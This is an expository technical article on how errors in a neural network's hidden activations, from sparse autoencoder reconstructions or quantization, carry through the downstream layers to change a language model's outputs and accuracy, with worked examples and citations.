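# Hidden-layer fidelity and output accuracy in neural networks

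## Hidden representations and what it means to replace one

A neural network turns an input into an output through a chain of layers, each of which takes a vector (a list of numbers) and computes a new one from it. The vectors between the input and the output are the network's hidden representations, or activations, and they hold whatever the network has computed from the input so far. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how networks arrive at their outputs, often replace an activation with a version rebuilt from simpler pieces. Engineers who compress a network to save memory also change its activations, usually as a side effect. Both groups then measure the distance between the new activation and the old one, and when it is small they tend to conclude that the network still behaves as before. This is sometimes true, but it depends on the layers after the replaced activation,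 which the measurement doesn't take into account.

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a network as a composition of functions, one per layer. Two functions are enough here. Choose a layer, let h stand for everything up to it and g for everything after it (the downstream layers). Then

y = g(h(x))

where x is the input, y the output and h(x) the activation at the chosen layer, or h for short. Now put an approximation h' in the place of h. The difference e = h' − h is the representation error, and the network's output changes from g(h) to g(h').

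Replacing activations h with h' can be judged in three separate ways. Representation fidelity is how close h' is to h, output fidelity is how closely g(h') matches the original output g(h), and accuracy is whether g(h') matches the right answer.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) begins its description of them with the residual stream. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector. Every later component reads from that vector and adds to it, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

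Two kinds of component add vectors to the stream. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head takes a weighted average of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds the result to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feedforward block) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. One attention block and one MLP make up a layer.

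Modern models normalize the vector before passing it to each block. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives a probability for each possible next token.

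*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. The formula y = g(h(x)) is therefore exact if h is the whole residual stream between two layers, at all positions, because no information bypasses it. If h is the output of a single MLP, the rest of the stream bypasses the replacement unchanged, so g must also take the rest of the stream as an input.

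### Where approximate activations come from

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few parts. Its encoder maps h to a much longer vector z, nearly all of whose entries are zero. Its decoder adds up learned directions, weighted by the entries of z:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

h' = W_dec z + b_dec

Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as a language or a sentiment. The function σ makes z sparse. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses JumpReLU, which sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimizes the squared error between h' and h, and some versions add a penalty on the active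 entries. This objective does not include the downstream layers g, so finding out how a reconstruction affects the predictions requires putting it into the running model in place of the original activation, as Gao and colleagues do.

Where the replacement is made matters a good deal. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2 models. The error as a fraction of variance was roughly comparable at the three sites, but replacing the residual stream consistently damaged the model's predictions more. They conjecture that one block's output is usually a small fraction of the residual stream, the running sum that later layers read, so even a large error in that output is a small error in the sum.

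Other interpretability tools replace a computation as well as a vector. *Circuit Tracing* describes a "replacement model" in which a more interpretable component, a cross-layer transcoder, replaces the MLPs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs and transcoders for all layers of the Gemma 3 models. One can also join two networks by feeding the activation of one into the downstream layers of the other, usually through a learned map. Compression methods change activations too. Quantization stores weights, and sometimes activations, with fewer bits, and the rounding shifts every activation a little. Pruning removes weights or whole layers. Compression is harder to analyze because it tends to change the downstream layers along with the activation. The compressed network computes g'(h'), so a mismatch in the output can come from the activation or from the downstream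 layers.

### Closeness of the activation

The simplest measure is the squared length of the error, ‖h' − h‖², which researchers average over many inputs to get the mean squared error. It depends on the scale of the activations, which varies widely between layers. Relative error, ‖h' − h‖ / ‖h‖, removes this dependence. Cosine similarity, the dot product of h and h' divided by the product of their lengths, compares only their directions. If h' is twice h, for example, the cosine similarity is 1 but the relative error is 100 per cent.

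Work on SAEs mostly reports the fraction of variance explained (FVE), for which *Aligned Training* (2026) gives the usual formula:

FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖h' − h‖²) / (mean of ‖h − μ‖²)

Here μ is the mean activation over the data. A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1, and a method that always returns μ has an FVE of 0. Some papers report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 − FVE.

These measures can disagree badly. Suppose a layer produces only two activations, (100, 1) and (100, −1), and the approximation is (100, 0) for both. The relative error is 1 per cent and the cosine similarity is 0.99995, but the FVE is 0 because the approximation removes the only difference between the two activations.

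FVE can also be high despite large reconstruction errors when a few directions hold most of the variance. In many language models, a few entries of the residual stream take enormous values, which researchers call massive activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction held between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Their SAEs rebuilt that direction almost perfectly. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is therefore about 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained fraction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the multiplier was roughly 890. The SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The 99.96 per cent figure is correct, but it is an average weighted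 by how much the activations vary in each direction, and the downstream layers may weight the directions quite differently.

### Closeness of the output

A language model outputs a probability distribution over the next token, written here as p before the replacement and q after it. Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which p and q have the same most probable token. It is easy to interpret but coarse, because changes below the top token don't affect it.

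KL divergence compares the whole distributions by summing p · ln(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. A known weakness, which *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) points out, is that it is sensitive to probabilities near zero, which are common in models quantized to very few bits. A token with a probability of 1 per cent in p and one in a billion in q adds 0.16 to the sum.

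The change in cross-entropy is a different kind of quantity. Cross-entropy is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next in some text, averaged over the text, and it is the loss that language models train on. (Researchers often rescale the change into a "loss recovered" score.) Since it depends only on the probability of the token that occurred, it can stay still while everything around it moves. Take a model that continues "She poured a cup of", with a vocabulary of three tokens:

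| | tea | coffee | milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, p | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| After the replacement, q | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The next token in the text is "coffee", which has probability 0.3 in both rows, so the cross-entropy stays at −ln 0.3, or 1.20. But the top token changes from "tea" to "milk", and the KL divergence is 0.90.

The two measures are still closely related, because the KL divergence is the expected change in cross-entropy on text generated by the original model. If the text had continued with "tea", the loss would have risen by 1.79, and with "milk" it would have fallen by 1.79. Weighting these changes by the original probabilities gives 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.1 × 1.79 = 0.90, which equals the KL divergence. On text from other sources, the change can be smaller or zero, and it is negative if the altered model predicts the text better.

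Cross-entropy over a long text can also stay the same because gains in log-probability on some tokens cancel losses on others. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) plotted the change in log-probability for each token of a standard text under four quantization schemes, and the changes looked like symmetric noise around zero. Such noise, however large, does not change perplexity, which is the exponential of the average cross-entropy.

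### Matching the original and being right

Dutta and colleagues found the same cancellation in benchmark scores. They compared quantized language models with the originals on multiple-choice and similar tasks, and counted "flips", answers that went from correct to incorrect or the reverse. In their main comparison of six schemes on seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points, but flips reached 13.6 per cent. Only one scheme, which kept 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, had a negligible number of flips. Counting flips also misses some changes, since a move from one wrong answer to another (as from "tea" to "milk" above) is not a flip.

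Rounding errors repair about as many answers as they break. Dutta and colleagues trace this to the margin between the model's best and second-best options, which is smaller on average when the model is wrong, so wrong answers change more easily. In a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, 5.0 per cent of the correct answers on the knowledge test MMLU changed, compared with 13.2 per cent of the incorrect ones, some of which became correct.

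Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark closely resembles the intended use. They argue for measuring a compressed model's distance from the original because users want a drop-in replacement, and because models with many flips did noticeably worse on a test of free-form conversation. That test has only 80 questions and GPT-4 did the scoring, so this result is suggestive at best.

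High output fidelity also does not show whether the remaining changes are improvements. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) separates the number of answers that change between correct and incorrect, V, from the share of those changes that are improvements, s. On a benchmark with N answers, the score changes by V(2s − 1)/N. With 60 changes in 1,000 answers, the score stays the same if half are improvements and drops by 3 percentage points if a quarter are. In 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, KL divergence tracked V closely but was only weakly related to s. It predicted the benchmark score across all 28 versions, with a rank correlation of −0.72, but the correlation was 0.00 among the 17 versions nearest to the original.

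That zero correlation calls for some caution, because Nikolić and colleagues set the boundary of the near-original group at a point below which the correlation was no longer significant. Another of their tests gives stronger evidence. They compared pairs of quantized models on the coding problems that exactly one of the two solved. The model with the lower KL divergence on a problem was the one that solved it 42 to 49 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

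*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result. Models kept their baseline accuracy as long as the KL divergence stayed below 0.01, and above that accuracy fell roughly linearly. The results are compatible because a very small divergence usually comes with few changed answers, so the score can't rise or fall much, whereas a large one comes with many, and a competent model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. KL divergence can therefore indicate serious damage and still be useless for choosing between two good copies.

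### Why only zero error is a guarantee

If e = 0, then h' and h are the same vector, so g(h') equals g(h) for any g, though the output is still only as correct as the original was. No weaker condition guarantees equal outputs when g is unknown. For any nonzero error e, suppose g outputs a single number, the dot product of the activation with K·e for some constant K. Replacing h with h' then changes the output by K‖e‖². If the error has length 0.01 and K is a million, the output changes by 100, and K can be arbitrarily large. So no limit above zero on the size of the error ensures that every possible g leaves the output unchanged.

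A trained network has one particular g, and the operations in a standard transformer are continuous, so a small enough error will change the probabilities only slightly. How small the error must be depends on how steep g is around h and on the error's direction, neither of which can be determined by comparing h' with h. The top token is even more sensitive, because a tiny change can reverse the order of the two highest logits when they are almost tied.

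A matching output does not show that the activations match, either. An error that raises every logit by the same amount, for example, leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues describe the same asymmetry between separate networks. If two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But two networks with similar outputs may have quite dissimilar representations. The researchers add that networks may agree on one set of inputs only because those inputs are easy, and that differences tend to appear on unfamiliar inputs.

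## Why equal errors can have unequal effects on the output

Two errors of the same length can change the logits by very different amounts, because the downstream layers respond strongly to some directions in the activation and barely at all to others. For small errors, the derivatives of those layers give the change in the logits, which can then be used to estimate the KL divergence.

### From the error to the KL divergence

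Write z(h) for the logits that the downstream layers compute from h, and J for the Jacobian of z at the original activation. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every coordinate of h, and each entry is the rate at which one logit changes with one coordinate. If e is small, the logits change by

δ = z(h + e) − z(h) ≈ Je

J is the product of the Jacobians of all the downstream layers, so an error can grow or shrink at each of them.

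The softmax then turns δ into a change in the probabilities. The new probability of token i is p_i exp(δ_i), divided by the sum of these terms over the vocabulary. Substituting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives an exact formula:

KL = ln(Σ p_i exp(δ_i)) − Σ p_i δ_i

In a power series in δ, the first-order terms cancel. The second-order terms come to half the variance of δ, with each token counting in proportion to its probability:

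KL ≈ ½ (Σ p_i δ_i² − (Σ p_i δ_i)²) = ½ δᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)δ

Here diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Putting Je in the place of δ gives

KL ≈ ½ eᵀGe, with G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

An error therefore distorts the output probabilities when it shifts the logits of likely tokens relative to one another. It has no effect if it shifts all the logits by the same amount, and very little if it shifts only the logits of tokens that had almost no probability, unless it raises them enormously.

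The second-order estimate needs only the first derivatives of the network. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that the term containing the network's second derivatives vanishes, because it is multiplied by the first derivative of the KL divergence, which is zero at the divergence's minimum, e = 0. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) notes in its version of the derivation that the logits are linear in the last layer's activation. For that layer, J is therefore the output matrix, and δ = Je holds exactly.

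Unlike the KL divergence, cross-entropy has a first-order change. If y is the token that actually came next, cross-entropy changes by about −δ_y + Σ p_i δ_i. Halving a small error halves this change but cuts the KL divergence to a quarter. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, checked this by adding random errors to the activations of language models. The first-order term alone predicted the change in cross-entropy about as well as it did combined with ½eᵀGe, and much better than ½eᵀGe alone. The KL divergence is the expected change in cross-entropy over tokens drawn from p, and it doesn't contain the first-order term because that term averages to zero over those tokens.

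Estimating the effect of a known error e doesn't require building the large matrix G. The estimate is half the variance of Je, and getting Je by automatic differentiation takes about as much computation as a pass or two through the downstream layers.

### An example with two coordinates

In this example, a layer has two coordinates, h = (0.2, 3), and the downstream layers compute the logits (5h₁, 0) for two classes. The logits are (1, 0) and the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269, so the network predicts class 1. The output depends only on the first coordinate, so J has one nonzero entry, 5, and G has one, 5² × 0.731 × 0.269 = 4.92. The squared length of h is 0.04 + 9 = 9.04.

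| Error e | Squared error as a share of ‖h‖² | New logits | Choice | Exact KL | ½eᵀGe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.3) | 1.0% | (1, 0) | class 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.3, 0) | 1.0% | (−0.5, 0) | class 2 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| (0.3, 0) | 1.0% | (2.5, 0) | class 1 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| (0, −3) | 99.6% | (1, 0) | class 1 | 0 | 0 |

An error of 0.3 in the second coordinate does not change the output, but lowering the first coordinate by 0.3 flips the class, even though the squared error in both cases is only about 1 per cent of the squared length of h. Deleting the second coordinate removes nearly the whole vector and lowers the cosine similarity to 0.07, but the output stays the same. Ranking these approximations by squared error would place the deletion last and would not separate the harmless small error from the one that flips the class.

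The flip has an exact KL divergence of 0.26 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the quadratic estimate is 0.22. The logits are linear in h here, so the whole discrepancy comes from the softmax. The estimate holds the product of the two probabilities fixed at 0.197, but as the first logit falls, the product rises to 0.25 at the boundary between the classes. When the first coordinate rises by 0.3 instead, the product shrinks, and the exact divergence is only 0.17. The estimate is still 0.22 because e and −e have the same eᵀGe, so it doesn't distinguish an error that reverses the network's prediction from one that strengthens it.

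### Random directions and the worst direction

Suppose that e has length ε and points in a random direction in d dimensions. On average, each coordinate gets 1/d of the squared length, so the expected divergence is

ε² tr(G) / 2d

where tr(G), the trace, is the sum of the eigenvalues of G. The worst error of the same length points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, and its divergence is ½ε²λ_max. Dividing the worst case by the average gives dλ_max / tr(G). This ratio is 1 if every direction matters equally and d if only one direction matters at all.

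In the example above, d is 2 and the ratio is also 2, which hardly matters. If we add 4,094 coordinates that the downstream layers ignore, the worst error of length 0.3 still has an estimated divergence of 0.22, but a random error of the same length now averages 0.00005. This is because a random vector in 4,096 dimensions has only about 1/4,096 of its squared length on the one coordinate that affects the output.

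Real networks are surprisingly close to this case. Part of the reason is that a language model often gives only a few tokens any real probability. If only n tokens have any, the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ has at most n − 1 sizeable eigenvalues. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed G exactly at four layers of GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 coordinates. The eigenvalues fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions. Wang and colleagues summarize the spectrum by its participation rank, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which equals k if k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Their measurements correspond to a participation rank of about 6 at layer 3 and about 30 at layer 11. The participation rank is never smaller than tr(G)/λ_max, so an error in the worst direction must have more than 100 times the average effect of an error of the same size at layer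 3, and roughly 25 times or more at layer 11.

Squared error, the usual measure of representation fidelity, gives every direction the same weight, which amounts to replacing G with a multiple of the identity matrix. This is a very poor approximation in GPT-2 Small, where even the best multiple differed from G by more than 97 per cent of G's size at every layer that Wang and colleagues measured.

For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, with 4,096 coordinates each, G could only be approximated from about 50 leading directions. An entropy-based count of the important directions came to between 3 and 6. These figures are probably too low. Including the omitted eigenvalues could only raise the count, and in GPT-2 Small the same count reached 131 at layer 11, which is more than an approximation with 50 directions can produce.

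Mudarisov and colleagues tested the contrast in models with 1 to 9 billion parameters by comparing errors of equal length, some within the span of the leading eigenvectors of G and others orthogonal to it. Errors within the span increased the KL divergence by orders of magnitude more at almost every layer. This ordering was expected because they had used G to choose the directions, but running the models showed how large the gap was.

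If an error e avoids the sensitive directions, meaning that it has no component along the k leading eigenvectors of G, then ½eᵀGe is at most ½λ_{k+1}‖e‖², which may be negligible even when e is fairly long. However, an approximation method can't rely on discarding one fixed set of directions, because J and p both change with the input, so the directions that affect the next token may differ from one sentence to another.

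Adding random noise to an activation is therefore a weak test of an approximation method, because a network may tolerate noise of a given length and still fail when a reconstruction error of the same length lies along a sensitive direction.

The same analysis covers rounding errors in weights. If quantization changes the weights of one layer by a matrix Q, and x is the layer's input, then the layer's output changes by exactly Qx and the network's output by about JQx. Keung, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Error Feedback for Model Quantization*, contrast the average of ‖Qx‖², which many quantization methods minimize layer by layer, with the average of ‖JQx‖², which accounts for the downstream layers. The second average differs from the KL estimate because it omits the factor diag(p) − ppᵀ and so also counts a uniform shift of the logits. Several training methods go further and weight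 the error by G, or by gradients in its place.

### When the top answer is safe

Many applications only need the most probable token to stay the same. Let a be that token, and let m be the gap between its logit and the second-highest one. If every logit moves by less than m/2, a remains the most probable token, because the gap between its logit and any other shrinks by less than m.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If every logit rises by 10, for instance, the condition fails and the ranking is unchanged. What matters is how the logits move relative to one another, and token i overtakes a only when δ_i − δ_a exceeds z_a − z_i. In the linear approximation, the shortest error that brings i level with a has length

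(z_a − z_i) / ‖J_i − J_a‖

where J_i is the row of J that belongs to token i. In the two-coordinate example this is 1/5 = 0.2, and the class does change once the first coordinate falls below zero. The half-gap condition only guarantees the choice for errors shorter than 0.1, since it allows for both logits moving against each other when in fact only one of them moves.

How easily an error changes the top token depends as much on the sensitivity of the downstream layers as on the token's lead over its rival. A lead of 5 can be easier to overturn than a lead of 1 if the downstream layers respond ten times as strongly to the relevant direction in the first case.

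The top answer can change even when the KL divergence is small. If two tokens share nearly all the probability and their logits differ by only 0.01, raising the lower logit by 0.02 reverses their order at a divergence of about 0.00005 nats. Conversely, raising the first coordinate of the example from 0.2 to 3.2 produces a divergence of 3.7 nats but only makes the network more certain of the answer it had already chosen.

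### Equal error and sparsity, different readouts

SAE evaluations usually report sparsity and reconstruction error. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that these two numbers together do not determine what a reconstruction preserves. Its Proposition 1 concerns readouts, which are linear predictors that a researcher fits to activations to recover some quantity. Deshpande fits them by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on the squared weights. The distortion of a readout is the squared difference between its predictions from the original activations and the predictions of a new readout for the same target, fitted to the reconstructions.

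According to the proposition, for every λ above zero, some activations have two reconstructions with the same squared error, sparsity, and average distortion over all targets, yet each reconstruction preserves some target better than the other does.

Two inputs are enough to show that reconstructions with equal error can affect the output differently. The original activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Reconstruction A returns (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), while reconstruction B returns (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both use one active entry per input and have a total squared error of 0.25. A readout with penalty λ = 0.5 is then fitted to each set of activations, with a target of 1 on the first input and 0 on the second. On the first input, it predicts 0.50 from the original activations (the penalty pulls it below 1), 0.69 from A and 0.50 from B. A therefore distorts this readout by 0.037, measured as squared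 difference, while B does not distort it. If the targets are swapped, B causes the 0.037 distortion and A causes none. The two methods therefore have the same average distortion over these targets, and a table listing only error, sparsity and average distortion would not distinguish them.

The proposition applies to refitted readouts, but a network's downstream layers aren't refitted, a limit Deshpande states explicitly. If a reconstruction rotated every activation in the same way, refitted readouts would predict exactly as before, but the original downstream layers would receive their inputs in the wrong coordinates. The same two reconstructions show more simply that equal errors can have unequal effects when layers are fixed. The output of a fixed readout that returns the first coordinate changes by 0.5 on the first input under A and doesn't change at all under B.

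Trained SAEs show a milder form of the same ambiguity. Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small. Within each pair, the reconstruction errors differed by less than 0.4 per cent, and one SAE had an extra training term that penalized distorted readouts. That SAE reduced the average distortion by 10.6 to 11.4 per cent but was clearly worse for about a tenth of randomly chosen targets. He then inserted the reconstructions into the unchanged network. The SAEs with the extra term gave a KL divergence 1 to 2.6 per cent lower than their partners on ordinary text, but their accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a test that requires the model to pick the correct one of two names. These differences are small and come from one layer of a small model, but even in the actual network, which of two almost equally close reconstructions was better depended on the inputs.

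### Where the local theory stops

The estimate ½eᵀGe uses derivatives at the original activation, so it becomes unreliable as the error grows. In the two-coordinate example, changing the first coordinate by 3 in either direction gives an estimate of 22 nats, but the true divergence is 9.7 nats for a decrease and 3.7 nats for an increase. The estimate grows with the square of the error, whereas the divergence eventually grows only in proportion to the change in the logits. In a deep network, δ can also differ from Je, which can make the true divergence larger or smaller than the estimate.

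It is hard to say in general how long an error can be before this matters. Wang and colleagues derive a length below which the estimate is reliable, but this limit is extremely conservative. In small synthetic models, they took steps typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the limit, and the direction they computed from G for a desired change was still very close to the best possible one. G may therefore rank directions usefully even where its values for the divergence are wrong. In the language models Mudarisov and colleagues tested, the estimate predicted the divergence well for random errors of moderate length. However, reconstruction errors are not random, and Delisle and Tan found that they can be large.

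The estimate can be badly wrong even for a fairly short error if the error crosses a sharp boundary. If the first logit of the example becomes 5h₁ − 100·max(0, h₂ − 3.1), the logits, J and G stay the same at h = (0.2, 3), because the new term is zero there. But the previously harmless error (0, 0.3) now lowers the first logit from 1 to −19 and flips the class. The divergence is about 13 nats, while the estimate is still zero. Many networks contain units of this kind, which output zero until their input crosses a threshold. Smooth activation functions replace the sharp corner with a curve, but that only helps if the error is short compared with the width of the curve. The output of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many MLPs, can even be discontinuous, because a tiny error may switch a token from one MLP to another.

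Errors at different token positions can also combine. Replacing a layer's activations usually changes every position at once, and attention carries all of these errors towards the same prediction. Let e_s be the error at position s, and let G_sr be the block of the full matrix G that links positions s and r. Then

eᵀGe = Σ_s Σ_r e_sᵀ G_sr e_r

The terms with s = r give the separate effect of each position. The remaining terms depend on how the errors at two positions are related, and they average to zero if the errors are independent and have a mean of zero. Suppose an attention head takes an equal average over 1,000 positions, each with an error of length ε. Independent errors largely cancel, leaving an average error of about 0.03ε. If the error is the same at every position, the average error is ε and the estimated divergence is 1,000 times larger, although the mean squared error is the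 same in both cases.

The full matrix of Mudarisov and colleagues covers all positions, so it includes these interactions between positions. The G of Wang and colleagues covers one position at a time, so adding up its estimates omits them. Approximation errors at different positions can point in similar directions. A quantized layer adds Qx at every position with the same Q, so similar inputs receive similar errors, and an SAE that has no direction for some property of the text will omit that property wherever it occurs.

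## How later layers enlarge a small difference

J is the product of the downstream layers' Jacobians, so whether a small difference becomes large depends on how each layer changes it and how those changes combine across layers.

### Inside one layer

A matrix W turns an error e into We, and the change in length depends on the error's direction. The singular values of W are the factors by which it stretches a certain set of perpendicular directions. The largest, called the spectral norm, is the most that W can stretch any error. A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.1 triples an error in one direction and shrinks an error in another to a tenth of its length. An error in a random direction typically grows by a factor of about 1.8, the root mean square of the three values.

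The nonlinear function in an MLP is often ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero. It passes on changes in positive entries and blocks changes in negative ones. ReLU can't enlarge an error by itself, but an error that pushes an entry above zero switches that unit on, and any further change in the entry then reaches the MLP's second matrix. Small random perturbations can cause such switches, and a proof in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) keeps their probability low by using an MLP whose output is constant in a small region around each relevant input.

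Many recent language models use a gated MLP, in which each hidden entry is the product of a gate s and a value u. If an error changes them by Δs and Δu, the product changes by uΔs + sΔu + ΔsΔu. The value therefore scales any change in the gate, so with u = 50, a shift of 0.01 in the gate alone changes the product by 0.5.

Attention transmits an error in two ways. Errors in the vectors that a head averages are averaged too, which at any one position can't enlarge them beyond what the head's learned matrices do. An error can also change the weights used in the average. Suppose a head gives equal scores to two positions whose values are 10 and −10, so that its output is 0. Raising one score by 0.2 shifts the weights to 0.55 and 0.45, and the output moves to 1.0. This effect disappears only when one position already has nearly all the weight.

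Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, measured the MLP and attention separately in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The spectral norm of the MLP's Jacobian was above 1 at every layer. Errors in random directions also grew on average, except in the first few layers, and grew most near the end of the network. For attention, the spectral norm over the whole sequence was above 1 at every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Copying may account for part of that growth. If 1,000 positions each receive a copy of the same error, the norm of the error over the whole sequence is about 32 times as large, although the error at any single position is no larger.

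### Normalization and the residual connection

To first order, an error e in an activation x changes the output of RMSNorm by

e⊥ / r

where e⊥ is the part of e perpendicular to x, and r is the root mean square of the entries of x. An error of fixed length therefore does more damage when the activation is small. RMSNorm enlarges x by the same factor, though, so it does not increase the perpendicular error relative to the activation. LayerNorm can, because it subtracts the mean first, and what remains may be tiny. Take the activation (100, 101, 99) and an approximation (100, 101, 100), which has a relative error of 0.6 per cent. After LayerNorm they become (0, 1.22, −1.22) and (−0.71, 1.41, −0.71), and the relative error is 52 per cent.

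Normalization removes the part of the error e that lies along the activation x, because that part only changes the activation's length. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that a transformer block with normalization at its input responds far more to the activation's direction than to its scale. If a reconstruction is exactly twice the correct vector, the next block's normalized input is the same as it would be for the correct vector.

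However, the residual stream still holds the doubled vector, and the next block adds its output to that vector. Suppose the activation is (10, 0) and the block adds (0, 10), which gives (10, 10). If the activation is doubled to (20, 0), the block still adds (0, 10), but the sum is (20, 10). RMSNorm turns the two sums into (1, 1) and (1.26, 0.63), so the following block receives an input with a different direction. A cosine similarity of 1 at the replaced layer therefore guarantees a correct input only for the next block.

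The residual connection carries an error e forward unless a block cancels it. If F is the block, including its normalization, and J_F is its Jacobian, the error after the block is e + J_F e. If the error doesn't change F's output, all of it stays in the stream. The block removes the error only if J_F e is close to −e. If J_F e is half as long as e, the resulting error is 1.5 times as long as e when the two point the same way, half as long when they point in opposite directions, and 1.12 times as long when they are perpendicular. The spectral norm of J_F doesn't distinguish these cases.

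### The Lipschitz bound

A function F is K-Lipschitz if ‖F(a) − F(b)‖ ≤ K‖a − b‖ for all a and b, so K is a limit on how much F can enlarge any difference. If the downstream layers have the constants K₁ to K_L, then

‖g(h') − g(h)‖ ≤ K₁K₂⋯K_L ‖e‖

where g returns the logits. When several layers introduce errors of their own, each new error is multiplied by the constants of the layers after it, and the results add up. *SIEVE* (2026), which presents a method for making vision-language models forget selected information, assumes a constant of this kind for each transformer block in order to follow an intervention through the later layers.

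If the constants are valid and the right-hand side of the bound is less than half the gap between the top two logits, the top token cannot change. In a deep network, though, the product of the constants is usually so large that only a tiny error would keep the right-hand side that small.

The bound is loose mainly because it assumes that the error points in the worst direction at every layer. If one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a Lipschitz constant of 10 and the bound for the pair is 100, but together they leave every error unchanged. Residual connections make the bound looser still. A block with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a bound of 2 once its residual connection is included, so the bound for 20 such blocks is about a million. The error would grow only about 1,000-fold if each block's contribution to it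 were as long as the incoming error but perpendicular to it, and it would shrink if the contributions opposed it.

Each constant must also hold for the worst input in its region. No finite constant holds for all inputs to attention, because the scores are products of activations and so become more sensitive to small changes as the activations grow. Normalization keeps the inputs to attention bounded, but is itself very sensitive to small changes when it divides by a small number.

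### Compounding over many layers

If each layer lengthens an error by a factor of 1.2, the error after 20 layers is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times its original length. With a factor of 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.12 times its original length. The error that reaches the output can therefore differ about 300-fold between two networks whose individual layers look quite similar. The position of the replacement matters for the same reason, since an error introduced five layers before the end grows only 2.5-fold at 1.2 per layer.

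In real networks, the factor by which an error grows varies from layer to layer. If one layer doubles an error and the next halves it, the error's length is unchanged, although the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. The average of the factors' logarithms is zero, which correctly indicates no net growth. The activation may also grow with depth. If the error and the activation both grow by a factor of 1.2 per layer, the relative error stays the same, and the normalization before the output matrix cancels the shared growth.

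*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2018) gives an early example of harmful compounding in image classifiers. Adversarial images contain small changes chosen to make a classifier fail. The researchers trained a denoiser to bring each adversarial image close to the clean original, pixel by pixel. The remaining pixel error was small, but it grew through the classifier's layers, and the predictions were still wrong. Liao and colleagues named this the "error amplification effect" and instead trained the denoiser so that its output and the clean original produced similar representations in the classifier's later layers. An ordinary reconstruction error of the same size would probably have grown less, because this error was left over from changes chosen for their effect on the output.

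### Order and chaos in random networks

For networks with random weights, a theory predicts whether differences grow. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks through Transient Chaos*, considered very wide, fully connected networks. Each weight has a mean of zero and a variance of σ_w²/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. A small difference δ_j in input j to the nonlinear function φ becomes φ′(u_j)δ_j, where u_j is that input and φ′ is the derivative of φ. The next layer adds up many such terms with independent random weights, so their squares add while the cross terms average out. The squared length of the difference is therefore multiplied at each layer by

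χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q G)²]

as Farid (2026) sets out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. G is a standard normal variable, E is the average over it, and q is the mean square of the inputs to φ, which is assumed to have settled at a constant value. Large weights increase χ. A function such as tanh, which flattens out for large inputs, reduces it when many units are on the flat parts.

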